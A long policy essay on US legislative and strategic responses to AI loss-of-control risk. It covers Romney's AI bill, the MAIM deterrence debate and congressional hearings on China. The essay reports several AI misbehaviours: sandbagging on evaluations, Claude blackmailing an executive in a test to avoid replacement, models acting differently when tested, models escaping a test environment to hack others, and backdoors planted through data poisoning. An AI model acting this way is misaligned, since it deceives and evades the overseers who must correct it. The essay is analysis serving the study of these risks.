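During training, the company follows the red-teaming standards, looks for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and finds none. It then runs the government's evaluation. The agent gives a would-be attacker no more help than they could find elsewhere, so the company submits a clean result. Its conscientious engineers also tell the review office about the agent's lying. The under secretary can ask for more material and may be alarmed by it, but nothing in it shows any of the listed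 risks, so the office has no grounds for prohibiting the release. The agent goes on sale, and at most the next study for Congress includes a page about it.

If the agent deliberately does badly on a biology evaluation, its deception defeats the test that the sponsors cared about. An under secretary could reasonably argue that checking for such deception is part of testing for biological risk, and so within the limits of section 5. That is probably the best argument for reading some concern with scheming into the bill, but it would still let the office look for lies only when they might conceal help with weapons or hacking.

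### How supporters described it

The sponsors mostly described their bill accurately. In their statements introducing it, all five senators talked about adversaries, misuse or national security, and none mentioned AI acting on its own. Even Hassan, who joined the original four as a sponsor and had raised unintended AI behavior at her 2023 hearing, spoke of "terrorists or criminal organizations". The bill's findings cite that hearing only for the dangers that advanced models pose to national security and the government's lack of authority to respond.

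Romney's language narrowed during the year. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Jack Reed's office in April, quotes Romney as saying that AI brought enormous risks to "national security and our humanity at large". In December he used nearly the same sentence but ended it at "national security". The proposal's name also changed, from a framework to "mitigate" extreme risks to an act for "preserving American dominance". Trump had won the election in between, and Romney now said he hoped to start a discussion with "the incoming administration". The sponsors didn't explain the new wording, but it would have suited that audience.

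Americans for Responsible Innovation took the opposite approach. Its release, written by MacKenzie, had a headline about existential risks but listed only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats just below it. In the release, Brad Carson called the bill the first comprehensive legislation on "the existential risks posed by AI". The word "existential" is defensible here, since an engineered pandemic might conceivably kill nearly everyone, but the release's mention of misalignment is much harder to defend.

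The release also reported that 61 percent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilization. Some of them may well have been thinking of AI that nobody controls, which this bill would have done little to address.

The Center for AI Policy praised the bill without making this mistake, saying it would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation".

### A first step, or the wrong step?

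The senators were arguably starting with the easier half of the problem. They wrote in April that their framework would be "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on other AI risks, and Romney twice called the work a starting point. The government already employed people who understood nuclear weapons and pathogens, whereas hardly anyone knew how to test for a model's autonomy. An office with technical staff and the power to stop a release would also have been very useful to a later Congress that wanted to address loss of control, because most of the cost and political fighting would have been over.

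Romney also seems to have been concerned about the larger risk. In June 2024 he complained that no federal regulation restricted actions "that could lead to existential, or health, or other serious consequences", according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Roll Call found just one mention of existential risks in a bipartisan Senate report on AI policy, released the month before, and its associated material.

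But the bill forbade the office from requiring tests for anything other than misuse. Senators who only wanted to start with misuse could have left the office free to add other dangers later. Even the Commerce Department's recommendations on which models to cover had to be based on CBRN and cyber capabilities, and only Congress could change the definition. MIRI had asked for a regulator that could adjust the compute threshold quickly, because it expected developers to soon need less computing power to build equally capable models. The bill instead provided for a recommendation to Congress every two years.

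The sponsors may have included the limits to reassure companies that the new office wouldn't grow. Roll Call reported in June that IBM opposed federal licensing of AI models and was sending as many as 100 executives to Washington to lobby on AI legislation. Moran said in December that the sponsors had received feedback from "across the tech industry". However, the April framework was already restricted to a short list of risks before the sponsors asked for comments. They dropped the license afterward. Industry pressure may therefore explain why the bill became less strict, but not why it left out loss of control.

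The sponsors probably saw the bill as a first step. But it would have been a poor first step toward controlling AI that acts on its own, because the next Congress would have had to rewrite the definition of deployment, extend the tests into the lab, and repeal the limits in section 5. The office would have been the main part worth keeping.

### What became of the bill

Romney had predicted in June that nothing would pass that year, because Congress moves "as slow as molasses", especially before an election. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it and never left. Romney and Moran were its only Republican sponsors, and the other three cosponsors were two Democrats and an independent, according to AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*. The Center for AI Policy immediately said that the bill had come too late for that Congress and called it a blueprint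 for 2025.

Romney retired from the Senate when that Congress ended. All four cosponsors stayed, including Moran, a Republican, but neither he nor any other Republican appears to have reintroduced the bill.

Part of the bill's title reappeared in November 2025, when Delaware Democrat Chris Coons and Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton led a resolution in favor of "preserving American dominance in AI". Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* explains that they wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. They did not propose reviving Romney's review office. In *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), published by his office, Coons said that prosperity and safety depended on America's "ability to win the AI race".

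The idea of giving the job to the Commerce Department also survived in a milder form. Todd Young's Future of AI Innovation Act, which Steinhauser and Carson endorsed, would have CAISI develop voluntary standards with industry. Young reintroduced it in February 2026 with Washington Democrat Maria Cantwell, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). A House draft that June would also put CAISI into law and have it develop standards, while overriding state AI rules for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

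OpenAI, one of the companies that Romney's office would have supervised, came to describe the risks more broadly than he did. Its paper *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists "loss-of-control scenarios" alongside CBRN and cyber threats among the dangers that a federal law should address.

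## How do deterrence strategy papers treat loss of control?

Romney's bill would have let a federal office stop dangerous AI, but it did not cover loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* came out on March 5, 2025, about two months after the bill expired. It treats loss of control as a serious risk but relies heavily on the threat of foreign sabotage to prevent it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

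Their plan has three parts. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, especially to terrorists. Competitiveness would keep the United States from falling behind. Deterrence, which they call MAIM, would use the threat of sabotage to discourage any state from racing to superintelligence by itself. Michael Mazarr of RAND, a critic of the plan, thinks everything depends on deterrence. He points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the three men expect MAIM to reduce all the dangers they describe, from hostile states and terrorists to AI that escapes human control.

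### Two reasons to fear a rival

The argument depends on what Hendrycks and his coauthors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A country with a small lead could use a recursion to pull far ahead. It could use its superintelligence to invent weapons that nobody could match, perhaps even a way to make its rivals' nuclear missiles useless. The rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully.

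*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that a recursion also raises the risk that no state could control the result, because AI systems would be designing their own successors with very little human oversight. A rival's recursion therefore poses both dangers described in the 2025 paper, domination by the rival if it succeeds and an escaped AI if it fails.

Fear of domination is reason enough for an enemy to sabotage a country's recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja write that even the country's allies would have good reason to worry about the recursion. Britain doesn't fear American domination the way China does, but an AI that escaped from an American data center could harm Britain just as badly.

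States would respond to a threatening project in stages. They would begin by spying on it, and then they might secretly sabotage a training run, launch open cyberattacks or bomb data centers. The most extreme step would be to attack targets unrelated to AI. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis explains that a state would want to escalate slowly because each step gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

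Under MAIM, a state would attack before the dangerous AI existed. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction in name, but under that doctrine nuclear powers deter an attack by promising to retaliate afterward.

### What each side stands to gain

With two states, each of which can race or refrain, the possibilities look like this:

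| | China refrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | The balance of power holds. | China dominates, or its AI escapes control. The United States has reason to sabotage. |
| **United States races** | The United States dominates, or its AI escapes control. China has reason to sabotage. | One side dominates, or an AI escapes control. Each has reason to sabotage the other. |

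Some made-up numbers help to show what loss of control adds. Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 0 and dominating its rival at +10. It values both being dominated and facing an uncontrolled AI at −10, because its survival is at stake either way. Let *p* be the chance that a state that races loses control of its AI. If it races alone and nobody interferes, it can expect

10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10 − 20*p*.

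Only the racing state's calculation depends on *p*. The state that refrained gets −10 whatever *p* is, so it has as much reason to sabotage the project if the AI is certain to stay under control as if the AI is certain to escape.

Now let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, and suppose that a stopped project costs the racing state 2. Racing is then worth

(1 − *s*)(10 − 20*p*) − 2*s*.

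If *p* is 10 percent, this equals 8 − 10*s*, so the threat deters only if sabotage works more than 80 percent of the time. If *p* is 40 percent, it equals 2 − 4*s*, and sabotage needs to work only more than half the time. A government afraid of its own AI is therefore easier to deter. This may be the most useful role for loss of control in the scheme, and it depends as much on what Americans believe about American AI as on what they believe about China's.

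Nobody knows the value of *p*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey is at best a rough guide to *p*, because an AI that seeks power might not get it.

Sabotage must also leave the saboteur better off. If it works 80 percent of the time, it cuts the saboteur's expected loss from 10 to 2, so it is worth doing only if the expected loss from retaliation is below 8. Someone who thinks human extinction would be much worse than living under a rival should assign loss of control a value far below −10, and *p* would then matter to both sides.

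A LessWrong post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, calls MAIM "demonstrably false" because it doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. That goes too far, because if sabotage is reliable and easy enough, and both sides know it, then neither side racing is a Nash equilibrium. A state that raced would expect to end up worse off. Critics can fairly doubt whether sabotage would be reliable and easy in practice, and whether both sides would know it. A state also has to notice the other's project in time and recognize that it calls for sabotage.

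### Can a rival see the danger coming?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford, who now heads policy at Beall's AI Policy Network, and Oscar Delaney of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence point by point. They observe that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. A state could creep toward superintelligence without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack.

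Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the 2025 paper does name a line, the recursion. They write that sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves. They add that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack on US infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested them.

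The comparison isn't very good, because everyone would notice if the power grid went down, whereas AI companies automate their research gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle may already be visible in the share of AI engineering that coding agents now do. If they are right, a rival waiting for a recursion would already have had to decide how much automation was too much.

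Abecassis also objects that a recursion is a very late place to draw the line, since it might finish before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections suggest it would take months or years. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult, because a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. A rule against building models that are better at AI research would therefore cover a lot of ordinary commercial software work.

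*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that Hendrycks and his coauthors underestimate how hard it is to monitor AI projects from abroad. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers.) Wildeford and Delaney worry about hidden data centers and training spread over many sites. Even when a foreign government can see a project, it may not be able to tell how dangerous the AI is.

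Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centers are enormous and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and that most labs have remarkably lax security. States could also demand inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis thinks this is circular because the threat is supposed to secure the inspections, but a state can't tell when to carry out the threat without inspections.

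Hendrycks and Khoja have the better argument about whether rivals can detect data centers. Spies and satellites can find one that uses as much power as a city, and with some luck they might learn that AIs are doing the research inside it. But loss of control is much harder to observe than a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior accordingly. If a lab's own engineers can't be sure whether a model would escape their control, Chinese intelligence officers are unlikely to do better. A rival would probably have to treat every project in which AIs do the research as equally dangerous, however careful its developers were, which would weaken any incentive to be careful.

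### Would sabotage work without starting a war?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good version. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going, only more slowly. He admits this is a small sample.

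Physical attacks have a similar problem. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

In response, Hendrycks and Khoja partly lower the standard for success. They say that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because a threatened state has to spend money on protecting its project that it could have spent on research. If the state refuses every demand for openness and carries on, its rivals learn that its intentions are hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the best chips' supply chain for months or years.

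This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way of gaining time, but a weaker defense of deterrence, since a government that believes it can win permanent dominance won't give up because of a six-month delay. Whether the delay reduces the risk of loss of control depends on how the developer uses it. Six months of extra work on alignment could be very valuable, but a lab that has just lost six months to Chinese hackers will be under pressure to catch up, and may well skip some safety tests.

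The danger of war is the most serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to nuclear retaliation. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia.

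Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence. They argue that states would be tempted to attack each other's projects even without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and gradual steps would make those attacks less likely to escalate. They also expect attitudes to change, and say the idea of keeping peace by threatening mutual destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

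Much of the risk does come from the race. But telling the world that attacks on data centers are legitimate self-defense might make such attacks more likely, and states could adopt the threats long before they agreed on the warnings and inspections meant to make those threats safe. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over something as apparently harmless as a rival's AI research. They make an exception for a rival that is visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when leaders might take risks like those of the Cuban missile crisis. The threat would therefore be most believable during an intelligence explosion, which is also when it would be most dangerous.

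Delaney's later *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. One reason he lists is that an escaped AI would be no better for China than an American victory. If China did expect to lose its power, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. That is high for something his earlier article said probably wouldn't work, but the figures are one researcher's guesses. He treats the three steps as largely independent, though he also says that China would be less likely to attack if it expected Americans to fight back.

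### Later alternatives

Three lines of work since the exchange offer something other than sabotage, and they give loss of control very different amounts of attention.

Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps, quickly in some fields and slowly in others, rather than in a sudden leap to superintelligence. No single moment would then give one country total dominance. He therefore argues that the United States and China should promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI development, and above all make their societies harder to damage. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium".

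Mazarr expects loss of control to come as a series of separate incidents rather than one great catastrophe. In these incidents, AI models would "spontaneously cause harm", and some would seriously threaten the American homeland. He thought the first dangerous events of the AI age might arrive within months, and the OpenAI hack of July 2026 fits that forecast fairly well. A country can prepare for such incidents with better cybersecurity and backup systems, and bombing another country over them would serve no purpose. However, if recursive self-improvement did produce a sudden leap in AI capabilities, a strategy based on gradual change would offer poor protection.

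His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to protect its AI industry from attack and develop defenses against enemies' AI-enabled weapons, and they explicitly don't propose slowing AI down. That makes the plan easier to accept for anyone who wants to beat China, but the plan offers little help if the danger comes from developing AI too fast.

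Rendall and colleagues give loss of control the most weight. They argue that an arms race carries the familiar risks of losing it or starting a war, and a new risk that humans end up under the power of AI. Racing makes the new risk worse, they argue, by rewarding those who cut corners on safety. They don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so they want the United States to improve safety both at home and with China, and to avoid provoking a race that everyone could lose. Beall said something similar after his trip to China.

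Abecassis would keep deterrence but set the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power in one place. Other countries can monitor a chip factory far more easily than a research program. But he aims to prevent advanced AI altogether for now and accepts that this would delay some of its benefits, which few defense hawks would agree to.

### What a Republican hawk gets, and gives up

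For a defense hawk, MAIM offers deterrence, export controls and a dangerous rival in Beijing. The AI Frontiers commentary notes that opposing China's AI ambitions is one of the few things the two parties agree on. A senator can talk about a Chinese lab losing control of its AI without criticizing any American company.

But MAIM is mutual, so Americans would have to give up trying to dominate the world with AI, because China would have as much right to sabotage them as they would have to sabotage China. Wildeford and Delaney expect that some would call this weakness and giving in to blackmail, and add that it might mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" MAIM is based on nearly the same belief, but its conclusion is the opposite, that nobody can safely be allowed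 to try to win.

The United States would also have to leave its own AI projects somewhat exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Delaney says that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should accept less than the highest level of cybersecurity so that other countries can see what the projects are doing.

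The Gladstone report and the sponsors of Romney's bill have been giving Republicans the opposite advice, which is to tighten security at the labs. Leaving labs exposed could also increase the risk of losing control. If MIRI was right that security against thieves also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out, an AI may find it easier to escape from a lab that Chinese spies can enter.

### American labs losing control of American AI

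The OpenAI hack shows that MAIM does little about ordinary domestic failures. A model that breaks into computers without permission isn't carrying out an intelligence recursion or bringing its makers closer to world domination. So no foreign government would have had a good reason to sabotage OpenAI before the hack, and sabotage afterward would have been pointless.

The best case for MAIM as a domestic safety measure is probably that the threat of Chinese sabotage might make Washington stricter with American companies planning a recursion. However, MAIM doesn't give any American official the job of testing a model for signs that it might escape, or the power to shut it down if it did. Those would have to come from a law like the one Hawley and Blumenthal proposed.

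Deterrence also can't be relied on once an AI has escaped. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that a threat works only on an opponent who can weigh it and wants to avoid the punishment. An AI that could copy itself and find its own computing power might not care about sanctions, lawsuits or even bombs. The paper recommends careful monitoring, experiments with rogue AI on a computer cut off from all networks, and specialist teams prepared in advance. It also warns that developers are training AI on public discussions of how to catch rogue AI.

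These are jobs for American agencies and companies, and a hawk could support them for reasons other than MAIM. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that competition over AI is partly a marathon, in which a country's score is its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this view, handling AI accidents well gives a country an advantage. Unlike MAIM, this argument gives a nationalist a direct reason to care about failures in American labs.

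### Who in Washington took it up?

The conservative press covered the paper. The Daily Caller News Foundation explained MAIM and kept both halves of the argument, including the possibility that a country in a hurry might accidentally lose control of a powerful AI. This is some evidence that loss of control can remain part of the message when AI is presented as a contest between great powers. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, favored strategic restraint, though its writer had never been fully convinced by the comparison with nuclear weapons.

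The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which praised the paper, is allied with Hendrycks's center, so its support is weak evidence of wider uptake. None of the supporters or critics discussed here names a Republican member of Congress or a Trump administration official who has cited the paper, let alone endorsed MAIM. Some members or officials may have been persuaded by it without saying so, or may have taken the parts they already liked, such as chip controls and staying ahead of China, which they can support without any theory of how AI might escape.

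## What did Republican members say when the argument reached hearings on China?

On June 25, 2025, three months after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Mark Beall made his case about loss of control in testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which studies America's rivalry with China. The committee includes some of the members of Congress who worry most about China, so its Republicans should have been the most likely to take an interest in loss of control as a security threat.

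The hearing was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", so whether the U.S. should lead in AI was not up for debate. John Moolenaar of Michigan, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, opened by saying that the country was in "a new Cold War" with AI at the center, according to the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

### What the witnesses said about control

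Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, did not mention AI escaping human control in his opening statement. He thought America could lose to China by frightening itself into slowing down or by carelessly letting China steal its inventions. Later he complained that too much of the conversation about AI was about what could go wrong.

Mahnken came closest to discussing loss of control when he raised a worry about Chinese commanders. In his view, they treat war as a science with correct answers, so they might trust an algorithm's plan and start a war they couldn't win. Even then, the commanders would still control their AI.

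Beall presented his argument about two races to the committee. He described the race toward superintelligence as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. He asked Congress to set up a classified program to test AI for "loss of control risk and weaponization risk". He also said the United States should consider narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

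Beall (2025) was blunter in his written statement, where he said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that America might need a treaty. He used neither phrase when he spoke, and "existential crisis" became "crisis". But he mentioned loss of control by name and asked for the testing program only in the spoken version. He seems to have replaced some of his most frightening language with a request that Congress could act on.

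Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and its head of policy, said that America could win the race but that winning wasn't enough. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) separates misuse from what he calls accident risks, in which AI does things its creators didn't intend. His example was an experiment with Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Researchers had it act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive canceled the replacement. Clark said that models from every major lab behaved similarly, though only in extreme tests so far.

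He concluded from this that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China." The experiment is an odd basis for that conclusion, since an American company's best model had misbehaved. Clark's better evidence about China concerned misuse, as Anthropic had found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek rarely refused to answer questions about biological weapons.

Clark's first recommendation was stronger controls on chip exports. He also wanted more money for CAISI so the government could test for behavior like the blackmail as well as the usual security risks.

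### How the eight Republicans divided

The transcript lists eight Republicans as present. In the table, a member counts as raising loss of control if he or she spoke about AI acting outside human control, no matter who built it.

| Republican | Main subjects | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar (Michigan) | Chip smuggling, export controls, lessons of the Cold War | China only |
| Darin LaHood (Illinois) | Whether a ban on state AI laws would help America win | China only |
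| Neal Dunn (Florida) | Claude's blackmail test, hidden behavior in models, red lines for Chinese AI | Loss of control and China |
| Dusty Johnson (South Dakota) | Data centers abroad, safety versus speed | China only |
| Ashley Hinson (Iowa) | Chinese copying of American AI, Anthropic's political ties | China only |
| Carlos Gimenez (Florida) | Did not speak | Neither |
| Nathaniel Moran (Texas) | Electricity, AI that does its own research, a red line for China | Loss of control and China |
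| Zach Nunn (Iowa) | Chinese military AI, cyberattacks, exports | China only |

Two Republican members raised both loss of control and China, five raised only China, and one raised neither.

Johnson is the hardest to classify. He said that what the members had heard "has scared the hell out of many of these committee members", and that anyone who didn't feel urgency wasn't paying attention. But he immediately added, "We have got to win." He said the witnesses had warned that losing the race could set off a global crisis. Beall had actually said that a crisis could follow if any nation built superintelligence, particularly a hostile one, so Johnson was treating a warning about the race itself as a reason to go faster.

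He then asked Clark how much getting safety right would slow America down. Clark compared safety work to airbags and seat belts, which helped carmakers sell more cars, and said he saw no tradeoff so far. Johnson said he wanted to believe this, then asked Mahnken whether too much emphasis on safety could cost speed. "Absolutely," said Mahnken, who suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. Lost speed was the usual Republican objection to the power to stop dangerous models, and Clark's answer was incomplete because an order not to release a model, unlike an airbag, doesn't help sell the product.

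LaHood asked how the lack of a ban on state AI laws would affect American AI. Beall said thousands of state bills would slow the country down, but the public wanted federal guardrails. He added that "laissez-faire" policy on nuclear energy might have led to an accident, and then to so much regulation that the country lost most of the benefit. Beall was giving someone who disliked regulation a reason to accept some of it. LaHood moved on to Clark without responding.

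Hinson was openly suspicious of at least one of those making the argument. She pointed out that members of Anthropic's team had held influential roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and asked Clark how the company managed potential conflicts of interest. Clark replied that its goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". He could easily answer her in security terms, but using them had not kept her from asking about conflicts.

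Nunn asked about the danger of an AI-accelerated cyberattack on the United States, but he had the Chinese Communist Party in mind as the attacker. He had just described Chinese software that could supposedly produce 10,000 battle plans in under a minute.

Moran, who is not the Kansas senator who cosponsored Romney's bill, spent most of his time on how to win. He then said that AI systems effectively write their own rules and would soon do their own research and development, sometimes in ways "we can't control". He asked how America could use this capability while keeping it from China, and what red line China must not cross.

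Clark replied that nobody would want a system that occasionally tries blackmail to design its own successor. Beall said the danger would start when AI could "build its successors", and that the government needed to start testing at that point. His threshold is close to the one Hendrycks and his coauthors set for MAIM, and he didn't limit the danger to China. Moran said "I absolutely agree", then added that America had to win the race. His reply was the closest any Republican came that day to endorsing a policy on loss of control. Moran introduced his own AI bill in 2026.

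A stricter count might leave out Moran, because he asked about an advantage he wanted America to have over China. Any reasonable count would include Dunn.

### Neal Dunn and the blackmail test

Dunn began with one of Clark's recent newsletters, which described Claude trying to avoid being switched off despite clear instructions. He emphasized that this was an experiment. He was disturbed that Claude had tried to blackmail someone he recalled as the chief engineer, with no apparent effort to check whether the damning information was true. He said he was no expert but was concerned by the idea that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data. He asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

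Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this kind of safety research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with parts of the government such as CAISI. He thought Congress should make sure that American companies kept publishing and that somebody closely studied Chinese models for the same behavior. He said Dunn would know if an American frontier model misbehaved, but not if a Chinese one did.

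Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI models could go into a "sleeper mode", acting one way for six months and then another. Clark said they could. Anthropic's researchers had shown that a developer could make a model that seemed fine until a trigger word or phrase made it do something harmful. He estimated that an Anthropic team would need a month to test a single model for this.

"I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said, and thanked him.

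Dunn asked Mahnken what terrible mistakes Congress might make in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Mahnken said Congress could leave everything to the free market or regulate too much. Dunn said he was worried about overregulation too. He finished by asking about red lines to watch for in Chinese AI and told the witnesses that Congress needed more input from experts like them.

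This exchange is the best evidence from the hearing that a Republican could worry about loss of control for its own sake. Dunn began with an American model and no foreign enemy, and he expressed a personal fear that voters would understand. But Clark soon changed the subject from Claude to Chinese models. That also changed the danger under discussion, because nobody at Anthropic had asked Claude to blackmail anyone, whereas when a developer plants a trigger in a model, somebody knows about it and means to use it.

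Dunn was right not to feel reassured by Clark's promise that he would know about bad behavior in American models, because companies have to detect such behavior before they can publish it. In 2026, a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings described three incidents in which Anthropic's models left a testing environment to hack another entity. The letter, which the Office of Rep. Casar has published, says the company failed to detect the attacks for months.

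### A rogue army, courtesy of a Democrat

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, gave the most vivid warning of the day. He played a film clip that he said was from *The Matrix* and told his colleagues that it showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that the clip wasn't from *The Matrix*.

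Krishnamoorthi immediately connected the clip to China, saying it was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. But he also said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe, and he promised an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. As Mowshowitz remarked, nobody knows how to ensure that. Still, Krishnamoorthi had proposed a rule for American companies because their own AI might be dangerous, and no Republican did the same.

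Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the most precise question, which was whether loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her five minutes were nearly gone by then, so she had to ask for a written answer.

By the test used for the Republicans, only two of the eight Democrats present, Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda, raised loss of control. Some of their Democratic colleagues strongly supported the AI race. Ritchie Torres of New York wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, arguing that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else.

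### Two events on April 16, 2026

Ten months later, House Republicans ran two public events on AI on the same day. The House Select Committee on the CCP held a hearing at 11 a.m. titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The committee Democrats' *Select Committee to Hold Hearing on China's Campaign* (2026) lists the witnesses as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, and Yusuf Mahmood, AI policy director at the America First Policy Institute.

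In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), Moolenaar began with chip smuggling and mentioned a $2.5 billion case that the Justice Department had announced the month before. On the day of the hearing, the committee released a report on how China buys and steals American chips and AI capabilities. Quaggin's newspaper account, *China willing to 'buy' or 'steal' US tech to get ahead*, describes lawmakers and experts at the hearing accusing China of both.

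Mahmood (2026) testified about theft in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. He described Chinese companies using fraudulent accounts to question American models millions of times and training their own models on the answers. He also warned about spies and hackers stealing model weights.

The part of Mahmood's testimony closest to loss of control is about sabotage. He describes a lone Western researcher who planted text in public code repositories, guessing that AI companies would train on it. DeepSeek did, and the researcher could then get around the safety rules of its R1 model. Mahmood asks what Chinese intelligence could do to American models with far more money and with people inside the labs. He cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and notes that attempts to train such a trigger away sometimes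 teach the model to hide it. In the worst case, an American model could become a "sleeper agent" that advanced Chinese interests on its own, without a trigger.

Such a model would look a lot like one that schemes, because it would hide its aims, choose its own methods, and behave well in tests. But in Mahmood's account, somebody in Beijing wanted it to behave this way. Mahmood could therefore start with Chinese sleeper agents, which Dunn had reached within a few minutes of describing a model that misbehaved by itself.

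However, some of what he asked for would help against both dangers. He suggested that Congress give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year, when it had received only $30 million in total and had 20 to 30 full-time employees. Engineers who learn to find a secret loyalty to China would probably get better at finding other hidden goals. A member who feared only Chinese sabotage could therefore vote for money that also reduced the risk of loss of control. Mahmood's proposed security standards for labs might also reduce that risk by making it harder for a model to copy itself out. But the benefit would depend largely on what the law required CAISI to look for, as the limits in Romney's bill showed.

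Two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", convened by their Republican chairmen, Eric Burlison of Missouri and William Timmons of South Carolina. *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026), from Burlison's office, had announced it a week earlier and promised a livestream. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story on the website of Dave Min, a California Democrat who took part, nonetheless makes it sound rather secretive.

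Republican members had planned the roundtable as a discussion about growth, defense, and beating China. Burlison, a former software engineer, said in his prepared opening that government red tape only slows American companies down and does not "make AI safer," according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). The guests included executives from John Deere and a manufacturing startup, as well as Beall.

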